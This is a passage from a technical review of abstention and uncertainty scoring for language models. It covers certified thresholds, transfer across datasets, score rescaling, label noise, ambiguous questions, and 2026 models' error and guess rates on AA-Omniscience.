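The merged score passed certification only in tests where at least one single score also passed. With the betting bound, the merged score passed in 2 of 136 tests and the best single score in 13. With the Hoeffding bound, the merged score passed in none and the best single score in 7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to merging, because several single scores each had a chance to pass and the merged score had only one. Both sides also had only half the usual calibration data, so this is weak evidence about larger datasets.

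*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) found larger gains in ranking. It tested two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models on factual questions, maths, reading comprehension, long answers and programming. A trained combination of scores had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of maths problems, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90.

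The variety of the scores that Chauhan and colleagues combined probably explains part of the difference from Kotte's result. They used agreement between samples, token probabilities and the model's own judgement of its answer. When they combined only token-probability scores from a single answer, the gain disappeared in 9 of 20 settings. They also reported the best of four ways of combining scores, which slightly favours combining, though they gave the single scores a similar advantage. They did not calibrate thresholds, so it remains unknown whether the better ranking would make a 5% error rate achievable. Phillips and colleagues did get better results at some strict targets by adding a correctness probe, but Kotte combined only scores computed from the model's outputs.

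### A search that can stop too soon

Kotte's search starts with 200 evenly spaced thresholds and drops those that accept fewer than 20 calibration answers. It then applies fixed-sequence testing to the rest, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of search to the calibration of machine-learning models. Each test can use the full δ because the search can certify a threshold that misses the target only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ.

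The guarantee is sound, but 20 answers are too few to start the search from. Even if all 20 are error-free, the Hoeffding bound is √(ln 20 / 40) = 0.27, which is above every target in the main experiment. The other two bounds also fail, because even a 20% target requires 36 error-free answers with the Bernstein bound and 26 with the betting bound. If the strictest threshold accepts exactly 20 answers, the search therefore ends there, even if a looser threshold would accept 500 answers with almost no errors.

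How often this happens depends on how many answers share the same score. Self-consistency from ten samples has only 11 possible values, and hundreds of answers may share the strictest one. A score with many different values is more likely to have this problem. On CoNLL, about 2,070 calibration texts spread evenly over 200 thresholds would put about ten in each step, so the first threshold tested would accept only 20 to 30. Merging scores breaks many ties, which may be one reason the merged score passed so rarely.

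Kotte acknowledges in an appendix that an unlucky result at an early threshold can end the search before it reaches later ones, but doesn't report how often this happened. The appendix also includes results from an earlier version of the search that had no stopping rule. At a 20% target, that version found a TriviaQA threshold for each of the five models with repeated samples, while the corrected search certified only one of the 40 combinations for open questions. The difference can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone, because the earlier search didn't correct for testing many thresholds, so some may have passed by luck, and Kotte changed the betting rule at the same time.

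Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar search in *SHIFT-JEV*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, three times each to choose from a list of options. In this small sample, the search failed at a 5% target in five of the six runs. One of these failed because the search stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although later thresholds would have passed. In the other four, no threshold would have passed.

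It can be much more common. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) worked on software that silences false heart alarms in hospitals, and wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be real. A search from the strictest threshold would have stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs, because that threshold silenced no alarms and so provided no evidence. When they tested all 59 thresholds, each with a failure probability of δ/59, they found a usable one in 17 of the 18 runs.

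The simplest remedy is to raise the minimum number of answers. For a 10% target with Hoeffding, if the minimum is below 150, the first test can have too few answers to succeed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a search that splits δ among several starting points fixed in advance. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this search to make the result less dependent on very strict thresholds, which accept few answers.

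### Thresholds moved to another dataset

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration set. Kotte tested what happens when they don't by applying thresholds chosen on CoNLL's news articles to WNUT or Few-NERD, and thresholds chosen on TriviaQA to NQ Open. The average loss among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The two exceptions both involved Gemma 3 4B, which answered almost nothing.

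The new datasets were difficult, with average losses between 40% and 84%. On WNUT, the CoNLL threshold lowered Qwen2.5-3B's loss only from 53%, when it answered everything, to 52%. On NQ Open, the TriviaQA threshold lowered Qwen2.5-14B's error rate from 75% to 44%, still far above the target.

In the main experiment, no threshold for name extraction or open questions passed at 10%. The transferred thresholds may therefore not have had a valid certificate even on their original datasets, so these 14 cases are probably not broken guarantees.

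Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after every input, and it too missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. This is weak evidence about adaptive methods in general, because the printed update rule is backwards and loosens the threshold after a wrong answer but tightens it after a right answer or an abstention. The results are consistent with this error. In eight of the transfers the system abstained on at most 10% of inputs, despite average losses of 45% to 75%, and in two others it abstained on everything. A separate monitor that is given the correct answer to every input, including those it declines, never missed the target on these transfers, but only because it answered nothing.

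Saeed and colleagues provide a better test, because their thresholds did pass calibration. They applied the thresholds to nine datasets with changes ranging from reordered answer options to new subjects, and repeated this for three training runs, giving 27 tests per model. When the score was the probability of the chosen option, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. A score trained to predict errors, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, reduced those counts to 5 and 3.

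A transferred threshold can also reject every answer. When Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from NQ Open to TriviaQA, the reverse of Kotte's transfer, the system answered no questions, even when they added examples from TriviaQA.

Fresh calibration data can restore the guarantee but doesn't always produce a usable threshold. Saeed and colleagues tested models on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial news posts into 20 topics. On these datasets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% wrong even among the 5% of answers it was most confident in. Further training in several stages, first on 300 labelled bank messages and then on other datasets, raised its accuracy on the bank messages from about 19% to about 55%. But when the researchers recalibrated on 160 more messages with a 10% target, the system still abstained on every bank message in the test.

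## Image classifiers: rescaling a score, reordering it, and noisy labels

Some of the models in Kotte's tests missed their targets because they were wrong too often, and others because the score ranked their answers poorly. An exact identity that follows from the definitions in Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* separates these two causes. Rabanser and Papernot mostly test image classifiers. Such classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories, so researchers agree more closely on how to measure their uncertainty.

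### Two parts of the error rate

For each input x, let η_h(x) be the chance that the answer from model h matches the label. At a given coverage, the system accepts a set A of inputs. Let A* be the set of the same size that contains the inputs with the highest η_h. Writing E[η_h | A] for the average of η_h over A, the accepted-answer error rate is

1 − E[η_h | A] = (1 − E[η_h | A*]) + (E[η_h | A*] − E[η_h | A]).

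The first term on the right is the lowest error rate that any score could reach at that coverage with this model. The second is the ordering loss, the extra error from accepting inputs the model misclassifies in place of ones it classifies correctly. A better score can reduce the ordering loss to zero but has no effect on the first term.

Suppose a classifier sees four equally common kinds of photograph. In this invented example, its answer matches the label for 100% of kind A, 95% of kind B, 85% of kind C and 40% of kind D. Nothing in a photograph besides its kind helps predict whether the answer will match. The score wrongly ranks kind C first, followed by A, B and D.

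| Kinds accepted | Coverage | Error rate | Lowest possible error rate | Ordering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 25% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 15.0 points |
| C, A | 50% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5.0 points |
| C, A, B | 75% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.0 points |
| All | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 points |

This score can't meet a 5% target at any coverage. A score with the right order could meet it at up to 62.5% coverage by accepting A, B and half of C. At 75% coverage no score can meet it, because the whole 6.7% is in the first term.

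The chance that an answer is correct falls between 0 and 1 when inputs that look alike carry different labels. If every input has one definite label, each chance is either 0 or 1. The lowest possible error rate is then zero until coverage exceeds the model's accuracy, so any error up to that coverage is ordering loss. This includes even a weak model's confident mistakes, since a perfect score would have put them last. Ordering loss therefore measures how much a perfect score would reduce the error rate, which can be far more than any real score achieves.

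### Rescaling a score

Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function keeps their order, so the abstention rule accepts the same answers at each coverage, as in the earlier example of squaring every score.

Some rescalings increase only in steps, so different scores can become tied. Histogram binning, for example, divides the scores into a few intervals and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its interval. Suppose the 100 answers with the lowest uncertainty contain 2 errors and the next 100 contain 10. Before binning, a threshold can accept only the first 100, for a 2% error rate. If binning puts all 200 in one interval, the strictest threshold that accepts any of them must accept them all. The error rate is then 6%, and a 5% target may become unattainable.

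Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason, although elsewhere in the paper they list it among the methods that keep the order. They suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores, which gives finer control over coverage but can't restore the order lost in binning.

They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts each category separately, because earlier research found that it lowers AUROC. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes the same study but recommends both vector scaling and a form of binning to improve the order. Neither work tests either method experimentally.

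Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct a network's probabilities. A classifier computes one number per category, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a constant T, which the developer chooses using labelled data. This can change how images rank by top probability when there are three or more categories. It can't with two, because the top probability then depends only on the size of the difference between the logits and rises with it at any temperature.

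Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs, whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At temperature T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system accepts the first input before the second. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. Raising T increases the combined weight of the other two categories relative to the top one. This weight rises from 0.74 to 1.43 for the first input, where both categories are moderately close to the top one, but only from 0.95 to 1.34 for the second, where one is nearly tied with the top and the other is far behind.

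Two inputs end up swapped if their order changes once anywhere between T = 1 and the chosen temperature. Such swaps therefore need not be very rare, as the paper argues they are, just because the order changes only at isolated temperatures. Only measurement can show how much this matters. Galil and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, but usually only slightly.

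### Four methods on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The first uses the probability of the chosen category (softmax confidence), and the second applies temperature scaling to it. The third, self-adaptive training, gradually replaces some training labels with the network's own predictions and adds an "abstain" category. The fourth averages the probabilities from an ensemble of five networks trained from different random starting values.

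They measured the gap between each system's accuracy and the accuracy of a perfect ordering, averaged over all levels of coverage. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table lists the gap first and the calibration error second, both in percentage points, as Rabanser reports them.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
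|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8.6 / 14.2 | 8.5 / 0.8 | 8.1 / 11.6 | 6.5 / 1.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.3 / 5.2 | 3.3 / 4.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 3.1 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 5.0 | 2.8 / 4.6 | 2.6 / 3.0 |

The difference between rescaling and reordering is clearest in the small network. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the network's calibration error but reduced the gap by only 0.1 points. Self-adaptive training left most of the calibration error, yet it reduced the gap by 0.5 points. The ensemble had the smallest gap for all three networks.

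Ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the answers, so reordering may not explain the whole improvement. Accuracy affects the gap even when the score orders answers at random. If overall accuracy is a, a perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c, while a random ordering has an accuracy of a at every coverage. The average difference is −a ln a, which is 35 points at 50% accuracy and 18 points at 80%. The gap also averages over all coverage levels, so like AUROC it can't show whether a strict error target is attainable.

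In an appendix, the researchers tested more directly whether a better order was possible. They trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features, much as a correctness probe does for a language model. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence lacks usable information. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew substantially during training for softmax confidence and temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for the other two methods. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, it stayed near zero for all four.

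Rabanser and Papernot also state that a small advantage guarantees a small ordering loss at every coverage. Their proof omits a division by the coverage, so the guarantee should be 20 times weaker at 5% coverage. A classifier could have a small advantage and still rank its most confident answers poorly, which matter most for a strict target.

### The same measurements on Gemma 3

The paper includes a preliminary test of two language models, the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The score was the probability of the first answer token. The gap was smaller for the larger model, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to its greater capacity. The fourth column of the table adds the gap for a random ordering at the same accuracy a, which is −a ln a.

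| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap | Gap with random ordering | Gap as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 11.4 points | 32.4 points | 35% |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 9.1 points | 25.7 points | 35% |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 10.7 points | 30.8 points | 35% |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 8.2 points | 21.9 points | 37% |

The last column is almost constant, so the larger model's higher accuracy accounts for its smaller gap. Its score ordered the answers no better relative to chance. (One minus this share is the prediction rejection ratio, a common measure that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.)

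The researchers also split the MMLU questions by how closely people and language models agreed on the answers. For the 4B model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the quarter they call noisiest. A random ordering never has a gap above 36.8 points, whatever the accuracy, so the score's ordering on the noisiest quarter was at most 14% of the way from random to perfect. The researchers attribute this to noise in the questions, but agreement is also low on questions that are merely hard.

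Temperature scaling again improved the 4B model's calibration without reducing the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

### A theorem that needs a correction

Rabanser and Papernot use five terms to explain the gap at each coverage. Bayes noise is the error that remains with the best possible answer to each input. Approximation error is the extra error when the model doesn't give that answer. Ranking error is the ordering loss defined above. Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks as the set grows. The last term covers practical problems such as imperfect training and changes in the data. On CIFAR-10, for example, blur, noise and other distortions raised the gap from 0.4 to 10.6 points at the highest severity.

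According to their theorem, the gap is at most the sum of the first three terms, plus the statistical term when the gap is measured on a finite test set. This is false as printed. Suppose the label is either 0 or 1, the chance η that it is 1 is 0.4 for every input, and the model always answers 1. The model is right 40% of the time, while a perfect ordering would make no errors up to 40% coverage, so the gap at that coverage is 0.6. Bayes noise is 1 − max(η, 1 − η) = 0.4. Ranking error is zero because the model is equally likely to be right on every input. The printed approximation term, the average of |η_h − η|, is also zero, so the sum is 0.4, which is less than the gap.

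The printed term is zero whenever the model answers 1, even if that answer is bad, because η_h and η are then equal. If we replace it with max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, the term measures how much worse the model's answer is than the best one. In the example, the new term is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the sum becomes 0.6, which equals the gap.

The mistake comes from the appendix proof. After separating out the ranking error, the proof replaces the rest of the gap with the average difference between η_h and actual correctness. That average is zero by definition, but the rest of the gap is 0.6 in this example.

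With the replacement, the theorem holds for every model. Bayes noise and the new approximation term add up to 1 − η_h on each input, so together they equal the accepted-answer error rate, and the gap can't exceed that rate. The bound therefore holds even without the ranking term, and adding that term can only loosen it. This means the terms don't form what the paper calls an "error budget", in which each term measures how much a remedy would gain. The identity for the error rate doesn't have this problem, because it is exact. The experiments aren't affected, because the researchers calculated the gap directly from accuracy at each coverage.

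### Errors in the answer key

Noise in the labels raises the first term of the identity. Suppose graders mark a share ν of right answers as wrong, whatever their uncertainty score, and mark every wrong answer correctly. If the true error rate among accepted answers is e, the measured rate is

e + (1 − e)ν = ν + e(1 − ν).

The measured error rate is never below ν, however strict the threshold. If ν is 3%, a measured error rate of 5% requires a true rate of at most 2.1%. For a model with a base error rate of 30%, this raises the required acceptance ratio from 8.1 to 20.4. The measured rate cannot fall below 3%, even if the system never makes a real mistake.

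The best recent estimate of ν from a random sample comes from *ListQA* (2026), which describes a new set of questions that one person wrote and a second person checked. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 8, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Most of these involved ambiguous wording. If each error marked a right answer wrong, an abstention rule could not reach a measured error rate of 1%, but it could reach 5% if its true error rate were about 3.4% or less.

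Older, widely used question sets also contain errors, though researchers have often looked for them in selected samples. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen sets, including HotpotQA and the school maths set GSM8K. In one problem from SVAMP, another maths set, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, but the answer key lists 9, so a model that correctly answers 6 every time appears confidently wrong.

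Wrong labels are much more common among questions that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers find difficult, have a wrong label. Correcting for the checker's own mistakes raises the estimate to 44%. Both figures are rough because one person did much of the checking and found many images unclear.

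*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. An automated check found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%. Most of these shared errors are therefore real, but a substantial minority come from mistakes in the key.

Even if key errors are spread evenly, they make up a larger share of the apparent errors at low uncertainty, where real errors are rarer. If ν is 2%, about two thirds of the answers marked wrong are actually right where the true error rate is 1%, compared with only about 3% where it is 40%. Consistent with this, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a set of questions about long documents, found that annotation errors were concentrated among questions that one system answered confidently and got no credit for.

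Rechecking confident answers marked wrong is therefore an efficient way to find errors in the answer key. But it misses wrong answers marked right, so the corrected error rate can be too low. A developer who corrects a calibration set this way should also recheck a random sample of the accepted answers marked right.

The grading method can matter more than the answer key. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) graded the same Qwen3-14B answers in two ways. On AmbigQA, a set of search questions, some with several accepted answers, a small language model marked 52.6% of the answers right. A stricter program that measures factual agreement marked 33.2% right. One cause of the gap was imprecise answers, such as "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". On TriviaQA the two methods gave similar results,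 71.9% and 70.6%.

### Ambiguous questions

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer could be 256, the total number, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. If the answer key lists only one of these, a model that always gives the other looks confidently wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how ambiguity affects uncertainty scores. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions, and people checked each one. The first question in a set has one valid answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third leaves out a necessary detail, such as which building the question is about. Only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct for the third question. The researchers tested 16 scores on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. The table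 gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over the models, for four of the scores.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus missing details | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

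Semantic density, which measures how much probability lies on answers close in meaning to the main one, was the best score when each question had one valid answer. It lost much of its advantage on the other types of question. All 16 scores did worse on average when questions had several valid answers, although some scores improved slightly for two of the models. A limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, also found a decline.

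The two kinds of ambiguity affect the scores in opposite ways. When a question has N equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 1/N. The negative logarithm of that probability is ln N, or 1.39 for four answers, so a right answer can get as high an uncertainty score as a guess. When a question lacks a detail, the model tends to choose one interpretation and repeat it, so its answer gets a lower score than ordinary wrong answers do.

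The second effect is worse for a strict target because it adds errors at the low end of the scale. However, its size in this experiment is partly due to the prompt. The models almost never asked for clarification, but they were instructed to provide only the answer.

Ambiguity may also be common in question sets that researchers treat as clear. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but their results imply about 48% under the labels they used, which came from a language model. That is the share at which Qwen3-14B's accuracies of 75.9% on clear questions and 67.5% on ambiguous ones average to its overall accuracy of 71.9%.

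Software that can recognize ambiguous questions can use that information to reorder the answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy tracked errors closely on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained a small network to predict ambiguity and added its output to an error predictor based on semantic entropy. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA and from 0.421 to 0.508 on AmbigQA. The ambiguity prediction added much less when they combined all six of their uncertainty scores, raising the ratio on TriviaQA from 0.787 to 0.813.

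These gains may not come from ambiguity itself. When the researchers replaced the predictions with the actual ambiguity labels, the ratio for semantic entropy reached only 0.671 on TriviaQA and 0.446 on AmbigQA. The predictions probably carry other information about which answers are wrong. The researchers also chose their settings on the same data they used for the reported results, which they acknowledge may inflate the scores.

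## Leading models of 2026 on factual questions

Most of the language models in the experiments so far are small open models from 2023 to 2025. The leading commercial models of 2026 answer many more questions correctly, which lowers the acceptance ratio they need for a 5% error rate. They also decline some questions without an outside threshold. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures both abilities with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

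### How the test scores a model

Many tests give a wrong answer the same mark as no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question, so its AA-Omniscience test penalizes wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, and they cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

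Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its accepted-answer error rate is 25%, because 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. "Guess rate" is a clearer name for the firm's hallucination rate, because it describes how often the model answers when it lacks the right answer.

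### From guess rate to error rate

Let a be the accuracy and h the guess rate, and leave partial answers aside for now. The model gives wrong answers to a share (1 − a)h of all questions. Its coverage is a + (1 − a)h, and its accepted-answer error rate is

(1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h).

This is no greater than the target α exactly when

h ≤ αa / ((1 − α)(1 − a)).

The condition is the earlier inequality with an acceptance ratio of 1/h. It assumes the model would have answered every declined question incorrectly. Some of those answers might have been right, but the test can't detect them.

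| Accuracy | Highest guess rate, 1% target | Highest guess rate, 5% target | Highest guess rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 65% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 47.4% | 100% |

A more accurate model can guess more often and still meet a 5% error target. At 95% accuracy, it meets the target even if it guesses on every question it doesn't know. Below 95%, whether it meets the target depends on both its accuracy and how often it guesses.

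A low guess rate isn't enough either. The lowest that Artificial Analysis listed in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. At that rate, a model still misses a 5% error target if its accuracy is below 16%.

### Results from autumn 2026

The table combines figures from the firm's test page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026). "High" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Two entries are calculated from the net score because the firm's text gives only one of the other two measures for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 has a guess rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which implies an accuracy of about 65%. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers 22% of the questions wrongly and has a guess rate of about 69%.

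| Model and setting | Accuracy | Guess rate | Highest guess rate for a 5% target | Coverage | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 4.9% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 7.3% | 63% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 50% | 9.8% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 69% | 11.2% | 90% | 24% |

The error rate rises with accuracy in these four models. Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, but almost a quarter of its answers are wrong. Argon gives the fewest right answers and is the only one with an error rate below 5%. Carbon attempts about 12.5 more questions per hundred than Argon, and gets 10 more right and 2.5 more wrong.

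OpenAI's newest models came out in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the max setting. GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but guesses more often, up from a rate of 50% in October. The firm ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't state the figure in its text. If its accuracy were 68%, the same as Fable 5.1's, 22% of its answers would be wrong. At 80% accuracy, 13% would be wrong. With a guess rate of 59%, it would need an accuracy of about 92% to meet a 5% error target.

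### How firm Argon's result is

Argon's 4.2% corresponds to about 62 wrong answers in some 1,500 attempts. With 62 errors and a failure probability of 5%, certifying a 5% error rate with the Clopper–Pearson bound requires about 1,525 attempts. Argon is therefore so close to the limit that percentages rounded to whole numbers are too imprecise to show whether it passes. Its guess rate is also the lowest on the firm's list, and the lowest of many measured rates is more likely than most to be low partly by chance.

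Partial answers matter even more. They don't count as wrong in the guess rate, but someone who needs a complete answer may count them as errors. If Argon gave partial answers to just 14 of the 3,000 questions and these counted as errors, its error rate would exceed 5%.

The result also depends on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a guess rate of 15% on September 30, using the older questions. That gives an error rate of 13%, about three times the October figure. For version 1.1, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

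The revisions could have removed some apparent mistakes, but they probably don't explain the whole drop in Argon's wrong answers, from 7.5 to 2.1 per hundred questions. If faulty questions had caused all of it, and GPT-6 Astra had also lost marks on them, Astra's guess rate should have fallen from 51% to about 43%. It fell only to 50%. The average net score across all models fell by 2 points, while Argon's rose by 4. The new questions may happen to suit Argon, or Google may have changed the model between the two tests. A developer who relied on the October figure could not be sure of a 5% error rate on a third set of questions.

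### Accuracy and restraint since 2025

Error rates were much higher when the test launched, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a highest accuracy of 39%, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high setting. Their guess rates were 64% and 81%, so about 50% of Grok 4's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a guess rate of 51% on the older version of the test, for an error rate of 23%.

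Most of OpenAI's improvement came from greater accuracy. If the guess rate had stayed at GPT-5's 81%, raising accuracy from 39% to 63% would have lowered the error rate from 56% to 32%. The lower guess rate accounts for the remaining 9 points. If the guess rate is changed first instead, accuracy still accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The split is approximate because the figures come from different reasoning settings.

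The guess rate didn't fall steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between the two, guessed on 92% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that GPT-6 Astra cut this to 51% without losing accuracy. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had been as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, 35% of its answers would have been wrong.

Google's models improved mainly by declining more questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, in figures Artificial Analysis published in March 2026. But the guess rate fell by 38 percentage points between them, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. At 55% accuracy, that means about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Argon was less accurate than either, at 50%, but also had a much lower guess rate.

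Knowledge still limits the leading models more than reasoning does. HLE-Diamond is a very difficult exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right and 58% of the knowledge questions. To reach a 5% error rate on the answers it accepts, an abstention rule for this model would have to accept right answers at 5.4 times the rate of wrong ones on the reasoning questions, and at 13.8 times the rate on the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra got half of the knowledge questions right, so its required ratio on them is 19.

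All these questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer the AA-Omniscience questions without looking anything up. Error rates could be much lower on everyday questions or with web search.

### What a threshold could add

Each row of the results table describes one point on a risk–coverage curve, determined by which questions the model declined to answer rather than by a set threshold. The table therefore doesn't rule out that Opus 5.5 could reach a 5% error rate with a threshold on a good uncertainty score.

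Opus 5.5 gives 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. To bring the error rate to 5%, a threshold must accept right answers at five times the rate of wrong ones. Carbon gives 58 right answers and fewer than 5 wrong ones, so the ratio only has to be 1.5. The next table shows estimates of the remaining coverage, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example of a continuous score.

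| AUROC of the score on attempted questions | Coverage at a 5% error rate, Carbon | Coverage at a 5% error rate, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 16% |
| 0.88 | 60% | 50% |

Arana and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.68 on maths problems. A score with that AUROC would be enough for Carbon but almost useless for Opus 5.5. With a score whose AUROC was 0.88, Opus 5.5 could answer about as many questions as Argon, at a similar error rate.

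These estimates may be optimistic. The models had already declined many questions they were unsure about, so the remaining wrong answers may be harder for a score to detect. The bell curves also leave out repeated errors, which can set a minimum error rate.

### Repeated errors in more accurate models

Suppose a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample for a share r of all questions. With semantic entropy as the score, the lowest possible error rate is r/(a + r), by the same reasoning as for the 40 wrong answers in the 1,000-question example. To meet a 5% target, r must be at most a/19.

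For Opus 5.5, a/19 is 3.4% of all questions, or about a fifth of its wrong answers. If the model repeats more than a fifth of its wrong answers every time it is asked the same question, semantic entropy can't bring its error rate down to 5%, even if the score perfectly separates its other wrong answers from its correct ones. For Carbon, the limit is about two thirds of its wrong answers. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure what share of wrong answers either model repeats, because each model answers each question only once.

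In the tests by Tan and colleagues, larger models made no fewer repeated errors than smaller ones. If this also holds for current models, a stronger model helps only by adding correct answers. Suppose a model always repeats its mistake on 4% of the questions. The formula then gives a lowest error rate of 6.3% at 60% accuracy and 4.8% at 80% accuracy, which makes a 5% target attainable in principle. Repeated errors would also rise from a tenth to a fifth of all errors, so semantic entropy could become worse at separating correct from incorrect answers while the lowest error rate improves.

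Tan and colleagues tested open models that are now two years old, so it's uncertain how far their finding applies to the models in the table. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 also differ in more than size. Training can change how often a model guesses, as the fall in the guess rate of OpenAI's models from 92% to 51% suggests, and it might remove repeated errors that adding parameters does not.

### A second model as a check

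A developer can also accept an answer only when a second model gives the same one. The fewer mistakes the two models share, the more this helps. If the overlap were as small as the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found for repeated errors, the check would be very effective.

The table below shows how the benefit shrinks as models share more errors. It is based on the answers of Opus 5.5 and Carbon on AA-Omniscience and on an invented figure for how many of the right answers the second model confirms, 80%.

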